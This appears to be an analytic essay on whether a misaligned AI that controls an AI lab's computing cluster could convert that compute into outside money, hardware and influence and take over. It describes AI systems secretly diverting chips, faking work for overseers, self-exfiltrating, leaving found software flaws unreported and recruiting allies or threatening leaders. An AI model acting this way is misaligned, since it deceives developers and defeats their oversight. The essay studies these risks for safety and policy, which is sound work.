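# Converting an AI lab's internal compute into money, hardware and influence outside the lab

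## The question to judge: is control of a lab's computers enough for a takeover?

A research cluster is the group of linked AI chips on which an AI developer trains, tests and runs its own models. Writers on AI safety disagree about what would follow if a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, took control of such a cluster. Some think this would almost be enough for a takeover, because computing power is what an AI needs most and the lab has a great deal of it. Others answer that computers produce only thought, which changes nothing until it reaches a network, a bank account, a person or a machine. The dispute matters because a developer has to decide whether to guard mainly against a model that escapes or one that stays, and a regulator has to decide which of these it most wants to hear about.

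### Models, copies and internal deployment

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Each running instance is called a copy, and a cluster can run many copies at once from the same file. The copies have the same abilities and, presumably, the same aims, but they work on different tasks. People in the field call computing power "compute", which covers both the chips and the time on them.

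Developers use their models before anyone else does. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them, and a growing number to run only there. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

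Staff can also have a less restricted version of the model. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal users can sometimes rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools, and that one AI system may direct others with little human oversight. According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models often have access to the training systems, the security controls, the company's code and the model weights. So the model that outsiders know least about often has access to the systems that use the lab's chips and to the weights it would need to copy itself.

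"Takeover" means something extreme in this dispute. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, asked in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, whether AIs could defeat humanity in the literal sense: kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. A slightly broader definition is more useful for judging the cluster. An AI, or many copies of it acting together, has taken over when it holds so much power that people who know about it and work together still cannot take that power back. A model that steals ten million dollars, or hides in a data centre for a month, has done something serious and has not taken over. Control of the cluster would be *decisive* if it were sufficient for takeover without further luck or help. (Whether a model would ever try is a separate question. Karnofsky sets it aside, and the argument about the cluster starts from a model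 that does try.)

### Three degrees of control

In an invented example, a lab has a cluster of 100,000 chips, each running one copy of a model. The model's weights take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. One copy per chip is a simplification, because a real model of that size would probably run across several chips that together serve many copies at once.

"Control" of this cluster can mean very different things. In the mildest case, the AI has *assigned use*, which means it spends chip time on a job that people gave it. For example, if it is asked to compare two training methods, it starts an experiment on 500 chips and reads the results. Labs that already have many agents working on their research do this routinely, and Delaney and colleagues expect AI research by AI to require extensive access to code, training systems and compute. A misaligned model with assigned use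 could do the job badly or dishonestly, but the chips are still being used for the developer's work, and the developer knows roughly what they are for.

*Diversion* begins when the AI uses some of the chips for its own ends while the developer believes they are doing something else or does not know they are in use. A rogue internal deployment consists of copies of the AI running on the developer's own computers without human knowledge or permission. Stix and colleagues sketch how a scheming model, one that hides its aims and pursues them strategically, might bring this about by gathering access and resources while doing research for the company. The AI can divert only as much of the cluster as it can use without prompting questions.

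Under *command*, the AI decides what every chip runs, and people can overrule it only by drastic means such as cutting the power. Command might be open or hidden. Karnofsky calls the hidden kind "fakery." He imagines a company that sees every sign of its AI systems working on profitable projects, while they actually use the server farm as their own headquarters. Hidden command seems much harder to keep up than a small diversion, because a lab that pays for 100,000 chips expects new models and experimental results from them. The AI would have to keep supplying real work, or very convincing fake work, with whatever chips it could spare.

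How long an AI controls a lab's computers matters as much as how many it controls. If the AI secretly diverts 1 percent of the example cluster for thirty days, it gets 1,000 copies for that time, or 30,000 copy-days of thinking. If it openly seizes all 100,000 chips and the staff cut the power after an hour, it gets about 4,200 copy-days. The secret diversion yields about seven times as much thinking, and the staff aren't looking for it while it happens. Open control has other advantages, since some work, such as training a large new model, needs a great many chips at once. Still, nobody can check the claim that "the AI controls the cluster" unless it includes how much of the cluster, for how long, and who knows.

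### The case that the cluster is decisive

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a short version of the argument in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over*. Wiblin asked why he worried more about AIs that hack the data centre they run in than about AIs that escape from it. Shlegeris said both were very serious, but he ranked the data centre higher because "that's where the compute is". A model that copies its own weights to outside computers (self-exfiltration) has to rent or steal chips before it can do anything. It has no money and no important secrets, and it might be able to run ten copies. Inside the data centre, there could be enough compute for 100,000 copies, each running, he supposes, about 15 times as fast as a human. If each copy thinks about as well as a skilled person, together they could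 do as much thinking as 1.5 million skilled people.

The argument looks sound as a comparison between two starting positions. The AI inside the lab has 10,000 times as many copies, but the ten copies outside are already on the internet and can open accounts, send messages and pay for things as soon as they have money, which the 100,000 inside may not be able to do. The argument leaves open how the copies inside would use their advantage in numbers. Shlegeris speaks of them "thinking about how to cause problems for you", and having more copies does not by itself let them do more than think.

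Karnofsky tries to complete the argument by estimating how many copies of an AI could run on the computation used to train it. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, just as developing Windows costs Microsoft vastly more than running it costs a customer. His figures are adapted from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and meant for AI that arrives around 2036. They assume that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time, a little over 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for about a year each. He puts this at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

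He assumes each copy has only the skills of a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader. Together, the copies can earn money, rent or buy more hardware with it, and find ways to run more copies on the same chips. He worries about them even though they have no bodies, because they could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and trade on markets. He asks the reader to imagine an enormous, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and thinks we ought to worry about them. He accepts that unplugging the servers would make life harder for the AIs, but thinks a large population of them would likely find some way to become safe from shutdown.

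Karnofsky's essay gives only limited support to the claim about a lab's cluster, partly because of scale. He is alarmed by an AI population in the same range as humanity's, and his several hundred million copies are some 3,000 times the 100,000 that the example cluster runs. Even with Shlegeris's factor of 15 for speed, those 100,000 copies are equivalent to 1.5 million people, or about 0.03 percent of a working-age population of five billion. His argument therefore applies to the cluster only if the copies first earn or seize a lot more hardware.

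Karnofsky states the other limit himself, in an appendix. If the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few sites that hold most of the servers. The AIs therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories safely. He suggests that human allies could rent the property in their own names, threats could make company heads or political leaders cooperate, a government might agree to a deal, or AIs that already operate military equipment might defend a piece of territory. All of these steps happen outside the cluster. His main scenario also assumes a good deal of further help, because AIs already work throughout the economy and many of them join in.

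### The case that it is not

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide "intelligence" into capability, roughly what a system can do when given a task, and power, the ability to modify one's environment. They expect capability to grow a great deal, but they think power will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing part of human work will consist of controlling AI.

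Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes a "long causal chain" between an increase in capability and its effect on society. It says that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so the AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In the example cluster, 100,000 copies might rewrite their own software until each chip runs two copies instead of one, but the resulting 200,000 copies would still have no bank account, factory or authority to sign a contract.

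The view does not depend on AI being weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect quick progress and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They reject technological determinism, by which they mean the belief that a superintelligence would remove every obstacle between capability and outcome. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A speaker on *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, made a similar point about competition between labs, saying that getting a model into use in an army, a government or a company involves so much friction that having the best one on a lab's server is only part of what matters. Narayanan again distinguished capability from outcome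 in "Intelligence Isn't Power", an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches a related conclusion by a different argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Yet physicists, for all their intelligence, do not run the world. He argues that power comes largely from authority and trust, which get many people to work with you, and much less from skill at scheming. A reader replied that this holds for individual humans, who each have only some of the abilities that power requires, but that it might not hold for thousands of nearly identical AI copies with shared goals.

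The reply has some force, and Patel's own evidence strengthens it. He holds that intelligence produces its benefits at the level of groups. His example is Britain, which built an empire in the age of the steam engine while Richard Trevithick, one of its great inventors, died a pauper. A cluster of cooperating copies is much more like a nation of inventors than a single inventor. But Britain also had ships, mines and people who obeyed its laws, all of which the copies lack.

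The argument from bottlenecks also has a gap, because nearly all its evidence concerns willing adoption by hospitals, armies and firms that take years to decide whether to trust a new tool. A model that breaks into a server does not wait for the owner to adopt it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) allow for this in cyberoffence, which they write has unique properties that let AI agents carry it out autonomously and has become an urgent risk. They still reject the belief that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, on the grounds that it assumes an endless supply of dangers. They would rather identify specific dangers and defend against each. That is a reasonable policy, but how well it works depends on whether the list of dangers is complete.

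### From chip time to lasting power

Both cases describe the same route and disagree about how hard it is to travel. It has five links.

1. Compute. The AI has chip time that it can point at its own ends, through diversion or command.
2. Thought. The copies turn chip time into plans, programs, discoveries or persuasive messages. (How far they can get without experiments is itself in dispute.)
3. A way out. Something they produce reaches the world beyond the cluster, over a network connection, say, or in a message that an employee reads.
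4. Money, hardware or people. The AI gains the use of an actuator, which is anything that turns a decision into a physical or social effect: a robot, a bank account, an employee.
5. Power that outlasts discovery. Once staff, police and governments know what has happened and respond, the AI still holds enough to carry on.

Conversion means turning computing time, or the thought it produces, into money, hardware or influence outside the lab. An AI could do a lot of this and still fail to take over. Within hours of discovering it, people may cut off what it has gained, since a bank can freeze its account and the owner of rented chips can switch off the copies running on them.

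Simple arithmetic can make a chain like this look too hard or too easy. If each of the four steps after compute has an 80 percent chance of success, the AI completes all four 41 percent of the time. At 50 percent each, the figure is about 6 percent. But the AI needs only one way to complete each step. If it has five independent ways out of the cluster, each with a 20 percent chance, at least one works 67 percent of the time. People who stress bottlenecks tend to count steps, while Karnofsky's appendix mostly lists routes. Neither calculation is reliable, because the chances are not independent. One failed attempt may alert the staff and close every other route, and an AI good enough to get through one hard step is probably better than average at the next.

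### Sufficient, necessary, helpful

Much of the disagreement comes from three claims that sound alike. Control of the cluster is *sufficient* if an AI that has it will take over, whatever else is true. It is *necessary* if no AI could take over without it. It is *helpful* if it improves the AI's chances. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Shlegeris argues that control of a lab's computers is helpful for a takeover. He says that 100,000 capable AIs thinking about how to cause trouble are much scarier than ten. Quoting him to show that a lab has lost everything once its cluster is compromised overstates his claim, because he doesn't argue that control is sufficient. Karnofsky comes closer to arguing that. After the calculation about hundreds of millions of copies, he writes that "this is most of what we need to know", and he leaves to the appendix the point that people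 could switch the copies off if the AIs had no headquarters.

Neither shows that the cluster is necessary for a takeover, and both give some reason to doubt it. Shlegeris thinks AIs at the level he has in mind could probably find enough compute to run outside the lab. Karnofsky describes a world in which people run few AIs but computing power is for hire everywhere, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he takes from Carl Shulman. In that world, one escaped model could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some allies, earn money and grow from there. If that is possible, the lab's cluster would give an AI a head start, but the AI might not need it.

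On the sceptical side, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide carefully describes capability thresholds as "necessary but not always sufficient" for impact. Elsewhere it goes further, arguing that because benefits and risks arrive when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, there is less need to worry about how fast capabilities advance. But development and deployment are hard to separate inside a lab. A model that writes the company's code and runs its experiments is already deployed, as Stix and colleagues use the word, months before any customer sees it. In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

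Nearly everyone would agree that controlling the cluster helps an AI, but it could provide anything from a slight advantage to nearly everything the AI needs. The value of the extra copies of itself that the AI can run there depends on which step is hardest. If the hardest step is finding an unknown software flaw, 100,000 copies can search in parallel and may find it far sooner than ten would. But if it is getting a payment approved by a person who telephones to check, 100,000 copies are little more useful than ten.

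## Judging what an AI could achieve by thought alone

Suppose the example cluster is perfectly sealed. Its 100,000 copies have the chips, the lab's code and whatever papers and datasets the lab has stored there, but nothing goes in or out. No real lab works like this, and an AI would need some output channel to affect anyone. The assumption is still useful because it isolates one step, turning chip time into thought. If sealed copies could work out nearly everything a takeover requires, a brief lapse in isolation might be enough to start one. If they could work out very little, the AI would have to do most of its learning outside, where people might notice.

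### Whether thinking can replace experiments

In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues against the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls thinkism. Kelly accepts that machines will probably become smarter than people, but he expects little to happen the next day, because without experiments an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results". He argues that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading all the existing papers, because they lack the necessary measurements, and new measurements on living things take days, months or years. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He grants that simulations help, but someone still has to test each one against the thing it imitates, at that thing's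 own speed.

Kelly is right about facts that nobody has recorded, but less convincing about facts that people have recorded and not yet understood. He gives no way to tell how many problems involve facts of the second kind. One step in the scenario he mocks is an AI that solves protein folding within hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most proteins in minutes, without a new experiment for each one. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades.

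Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, argued the other side in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After about a month and a half, humanity has 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture from a universe with different physics. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. A civilisation full of Einsteins has little else to study, and by the fifth picture its physicists can predict roughly what they will see. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

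Yudkowsky relies on the fact that one bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one person out of eight billion, so four million bits could in principle settle a lot. But he also notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. When an apple falls one metre, the predictions of Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by about one part in 10^16, which is too small for a webcam to record. The three frames might lead a brilliant observer to think of general relativity, but they would give no reason to prefer it to Newton's theory. Sealed copies would have the same problem with any two theories that fit all their stored data. They could favour the simpler theory, but they couldn't run an experiment to decide between the two.

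The story's ending also gives less support than people may remember to the idea that a sealed cluster could achieve much by thought alone. The humans are living in a simulation run by the aliens, and they take over the aliens' world in three days of alien time, which is half a billion years of their own. To do this, they talk the aliens into giving them internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, send orders to laboratories and find someone to do the manual work. So the story is mostly about how fast a mind could move once it had access to the outside world.

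*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a more practical reply to Kelly. It concedes that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait. If a shopping trip takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to 1.2, most of it spent in the shop. But it also lists ways to wait less. A good enough thinker might notice that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, combine several tests in one, build equipment that experiments faster, or design a device that works whichever of ten guesses is true.

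Most of these still require a laboratory. Inside a sealed cluster, the copies could reinterpret old data, run simulations in place of slower tests, and design the device that works under all ten guesses, but they couldn't build it. The supplement's example of people removing bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years with better methods and equipment. The project shows how much a clever change of method can speed up work, but it still took thirteen years, two fewer than planned, and many rooms of machines.

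Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to make the dispute more exact in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster a task would go if the mind doing it were smarter. An economist might similarly ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker and nothing else changed. Five things can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints that come from people, and the laws of physics. Given time, intelligence can get around some of them, for example by inventing a laboratory method to replace slow studies in live animals. Amodei thinks AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years.

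The AI in that forecast uses the internet, directs experiments and operates laboratory equipment. People who worry about the cluster sometimes borrow the forecast because Amodei calls this AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a sealed data centre, missing data and the slowness of the outside world would not only delay the AI but stop any task that needed a new measurement. Amodei's question is still the right one, and the answer varies a great deal between tasks.

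### Reed's argument that skill comes from practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) takes the sceptical case further than Kelly, who says that a sealed AI could not finish its research. Reed says it could not even become good at most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an isolated AI that keeps improving itself to get steadily better at its tests while its real abilities lag behind.

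1. Most skills come only with practice, for an AI as for a person.
2. For most tasks, no AI company holds data on which a model could practise.
3. Learning more from each example would not help, because for most tasks the relevant data do not exist.
4. Simulation and synthetic data cannot fill the gap.
5. The data will therefore appear only as people use AI throughout the economy.

Reed supports the need for practice by pointing to how uneven current models are. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI. Mechanize says each task takes one engineer about a week and fixes a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed thinks companies would not need to pay for so many of these tasks if training on some made models good at everything else.

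His claim about data depends on the difference between a description of a task and a record of someone doing it. Programmers leave behind the code itself, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. Most other work leaves only advice and commentary, and he compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary without any games. Learning to predict every word of a president's biography would not teach a model how to become president.

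Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't supply what is missing. The first is that the copies couldn't tell whether their simulation was right. Even in programming, where checks are good, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test made from real software repairs. The second reason, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that buyers reveal what they want only by buying, so the data don't exist before a product goes on sale. Reed compares the AI that emerges from a year of private study to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game that he always loses despite preparing for weeks.

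The argument is careful, and every premise has its critics.

The mathematics results of 2026 cast some doubt on the need for practice, because the models solved problems that nobody had solved before and so could not have practised on the solutions. But the models had practised mathematics, so the results show only that skill carries over from solved problems to unsolved ones in the same field. That is a weaker claim than that skill carries over from mathematics to diplomacy, and Reed could accept it and keep most of the argument.

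The premise that companies lack data is open to doubt because AI models are already deployed. A developer's computers may hold records of customers doing legal, commercial and technical work with its models. Reed allows that a company can learn from its own use of AI in coding and in some marketing, communications and legal work. How much of the economy such records cover is an empirical question, and he admits that his view of the data is partly a guess.

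Most of the technical debate is about sample efficiency, the ability to learn from fewer examples. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, between fifty thousand and a million times as many. If an AI could close that gap, even sparse records might be enough to learn from.

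Patel argues that making models bigger will not close it, and the mathematics bears him out. A standard formula, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, gives a model's prediction error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28. When a developer divides its computing budget between size and data in the best way, the size term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all. Its data term could then be 1.82 times as big for the same total error, which allows it to train on 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. Set against a gap of at least fifty thousand, that is very little, so any large gain has to come from a different way of learning.

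*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the gap between human and machine learning comes from an unfair comparison. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent almost two decades learning how objects move. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who took a simple video game and disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects that players recognise from ordinary life. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but with the main visual cues hidden together they needed more than twenty, and their exploration became close to random. The essay concludes that learning can be improved, but that most of the improvements would use more computing power than today's models do, which the cluster could supply. In the comments, the neuroscience-minded researcher Steven Byrnes objects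 that a real difference remains. He argues that if any existing program could spend eighteen years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in thirty hours, somebody would have built a self-driving car that way.

Reed replies that a better learner gains nothing when it has no relevant data. That seems too strong, since a textbook on negotiation contains some information about negotiating. The more serious objection is that an AI could use its time inside to become a very fast learner, then pick up the skills it needs soon after it gets out. Reed answers that nobody can perfect a learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. But a cluster can hold thousands of games, programs and scientific datasets, and the copies can measure how quickly a new method lets them master an unfamiliar one. It is unknown whether an AI that learns games quickly would also learn politics quickly.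 Reed's answer looks like the least secure step in his argument, and much of the argument depends on it.

The case for simulation is strong where people know the rules. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after 13,300 years of simulated play, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention in their supplement AIs that learned to control robots, in some cases entirely in simulation. Those examples don't refute Hayek's point, because nobody can write down the rules for how millions of buyers will react to something new.

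Even if Reed is right at every step, he shows only that private research will not quickly produce superintelligence in every field. He infers that AI policy's growing focus on internal deployment may well be misplaced, but a takeover might not require skill in every field. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the same supplement, says that a strong advantage in one or two respects may be enough, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as a comparison. They are a poor model for an AI confined to a lab, because they had ships, steel and local allies. The policy question therefore depends on which skills an AI could perfect inside the lab.

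### A rule for sorting problems

A simple rule predicts much of the answer: can the copies check, inside the cluster, whether they have succeeded?

If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right and all 100,000 copies try once, about ten will succeed, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 20,000. A perfect check would let the copies discard the failures and keep the ten. Without a check, they would have 100,000 plausible answers and no idea which ten are correct, and adding copies would only produce more answers they can't tell apart.

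Most real checks are useful but imperfect, and even a small error rate can leave the copies with mostly wrong answers. Suppose they produce ten right answers and about 100,000 wrong ones. A check that passes every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones would leave them with ten right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about one in a hundred of the answers they trust would be right. Reed's worry about tests is based on this arithmetic, and the problem gets worse when the copies train on the answers that passed.

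The rule depends on whether an answer can be checked inside the cluster, not on how hard the problem is. A computer may need only minutes to verify a proof that took humanity centuries to find, but it may be unable to answer an easy question from inside the cluster, such as whether a particular customer will like a particular chair.

### Mathematics, algorithms and software

In mathematics the check can be nearly perfect. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Running it requires no laboratory or outside opinion, so it would work just as well on a sealed cluster.

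AI made major progress on such problems in 2026. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which ranged from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. The company estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at its customer prices for an existing model, and the model afterwards wrote a Lean proof of each result. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent. That is a remarkable rate for unsolved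 problems, and a cluster with a reliable check can discard its failed attempts at the rest.

A result from the same month shows particularly well what thought can do with old material. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and for decades nobody found a substantially better one. Nor did anyone find a method substantially better than n³ steps for computing the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points. Computer scientists came to assume that no real improvement was possible on either problem, and based many other results on that assumption. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

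Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the algorithm behind both improvements. The algorithm computes selected entries of the product of two long, thin tables of numbers, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns. The full product has N² entries, but the problem requires only N²/√D of them. Working these out one at a time takes N²√D operations, and the fast methods for computing the whole table take slightly more than N². Claude's algorithm starts from a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982, itself based on an identity of Arnold Schönhage's, and leaves out the operations that serve only unwanted entries. This reduces the number of operations to about N²/D^0.063. Earlier papers, including one that Vassilevska Williams co-wrote, had shown how to turn 3SUM and the shortest-path problem into problems of this kind. The two authors had tried similar ideas with other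 identities and failed.

So nearly every ingredient was already in the published literature, some for more than forty years, and no experiment was needed. This is very close to what Yudkowsky meant when he wrote that people make poor use of the evidence they have. Claude also checked the main results in Lean, while the human authors simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm.

Many copies can also work together on one large proof. Mathematicians had expected it to take several years to translate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. SiliconANGLE reported that a model at Anthropic did it in 11 days. Several dozen agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced 6 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models write. If each copy in the example cluster wrote 50 tokens a second, together they would write that much in 20 minutes,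 although the real work would take longer because later theorems depend on earlier ones. Anthropic's first attempt failed, and the breakthrough came when it gave the model an open-source tool for planning long tasks. A sealed AI would need to have such a tool in storage or write its own.

Software is a little harder to check perfectly. Tests show that a program works on the cases someone has tried, while a formal proof can cover every case. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most purposes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some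 cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

The proofs cover only the properties someone wrote down. One of them rules out memory errors in certain test programs for inputs up to a set size, but other kinds of failure remain possible. The repaired bugs matter as much as the proofs for judging what the cluster could achieve, because copies that can find and fix a flaw in software can also leave it unreported. Where the lab has stored a program's code, they can confirm the flaw without contacting anyone.

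### Biology, engineering, markets and politics

Biology has some useful partial checks, but much still has to be settled by laboratory experiments. In *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* (2023), Yeh, Norn and colleagues used AI to design new versions of the enzymes that make fireflies glow. Of the 7,648 designs they made and tested, three produced light. They then changed the best one piece by piece, measuring the variants, until it shone more than a hundred times as brightly. For a different light-producing chemical, they had better design software and what they had learned in the earlier round, and two of 46 designs worked.

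A sealed cluster could have produced all 7,648 designs, but finding the three worth keeping, and learning from them how to design the next 46, took experiments. The success rate rose about a hundredfold between the two rounds, partly because of better computation. Kelly is right that the experiments were unavoidable, but better thinking reduces the number needed, as his critics argue.

Engineers know the relevant physics better, but they still rely heavily on building things. One writer in a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI calls this part of the work "perspiration" and gives the design of a new rocket as an example. Some of what engineers know is also not recorded on any computer. On his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith describes the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chip-making machines. If one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be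 a millimetre high. Smith says that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how the company makes them, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. He thinks AI could learn such tricks by watching workers through cameras and sensors, which is plausible, but the learning would have to happen in the factory.

The copies could partly check trading strategies by testing them on stored prices, and could find several that would have made a fortune. But these results are easy to trust too much. With 100,000 copies searching the same price history, some strategies will fit it by luck, and the stored prices don't show how other traders would change their behaviour when someone new starts to trade. An AI that sells a product also faces Hayek's problem.

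Politics is the area where sealed copies have the least to check their ideas against. Smith quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and people are already close to that limit. But an AI seeking power mainly needs to change what particular people do, which is different from forecasting. Copies could rehearse an argument on one another for years, but they would learn how copies respond to it rather than how people do.

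Smith also gives a reason to think these boundaries could move. Human language follows patterns too complicated for anyone to write down as laws, yet models learned them from text. He suspects that economics, politics and some physical processes contain similar patterns, which he calls "cloud laws". If he's right, stored data about society contain patterns that nobody has found yet. A sealed AI could discover one and test it on data it had set aside, but it couldn't be sure the pattern still held.

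### Working through one technology

Broad categories are of limited use because an assessor usually has to judge a specific claim, such as that an AI could invent some device within a month. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might be but very little about how difficult specific technologies are. It recommends defining one technology concretely, stating what you assume about the AI, and then estimating how long the AI would need or what resources it would use.

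A harmless example is a cheap battery cell for storing solar power at home. Suppose the cell must contain no lithium, and a test must have shown that it still holds 80 percent of its original charge after 4,000 full cycles, or about eleven years of daily use.

This estimate is for an AI running on the example cluster, assuming each copy is as good as a skilled battery chemist and 15 times as fast. The copies do more than 4,000 years of skilled work in a day. In one version of the estimate the cluster is sealed, while in the others it sends designs to an ordinary laboratory, which builds and tests the cells.

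The estimate then depends almost entirely on how long the tests take. If one full charge and discharge takes four hours, 4,000 of them take 16,000 hours, or 22 months. Designers don't need to wait that long between attempts, because a battery's early cycles give a good idea of how it will age. Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) used such predictions to search 224 ways of fast-charging a battery in 16 days. Testing them all fully would have taken more than 500 days. Suppose 100 cycles, which take about 17 days, are enough for a prediction. The laboratory needs another two weeks to make the cells, so a round lasts a month. Suppose also that a human team thinks for two months between rounds and needs ten rounds.

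| Who designs the cell | Design rounds | Time for the rounds | Final test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 10 | 30 months | 22 months | 52 months |
| Copies that guess no better | 10 | 10 months | 22 months | 32 months |
| Copies that guess much better | 3 | 3 months | 22 months | 25 months |
| Sealed copies | 0 | none | none | A design, but no tested cell |

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows which factors most affect the total time. Making the copies a hundred times faster barely affects it, because their thinking already takes almost no time. Making them better at guessing saves several months. The largest saving depends on the buyers rather than the AI. If buyers accept a prediction in place of the final test, the human team needs 30 months and the best copies need three, a tenfold difference compared with a twofold one under the full test. An AI working for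 itself might well skip the final test, since it has no customers to satisfy and can accept a cell that sometimes fails.

Epoch argues that estimates for weaker AIs are useful even if nobody can model a superintelligence, because if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A smarter AI might therefore need less than the three months in the table. The assumptions about equipment matter at least as much as those about intelligence. The only public example of such an analysis that Epoch could think of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that could double in size within weeks. Binder assumes an economy with abundant robot labour, which a sealed cluster lacks.

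### Results and effects

A good design can go unbuilt for a long time. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and as Epoch AI points out, the first rocket reached space 41 years later. His result was correct, but putting it to use took other people with factories and money.

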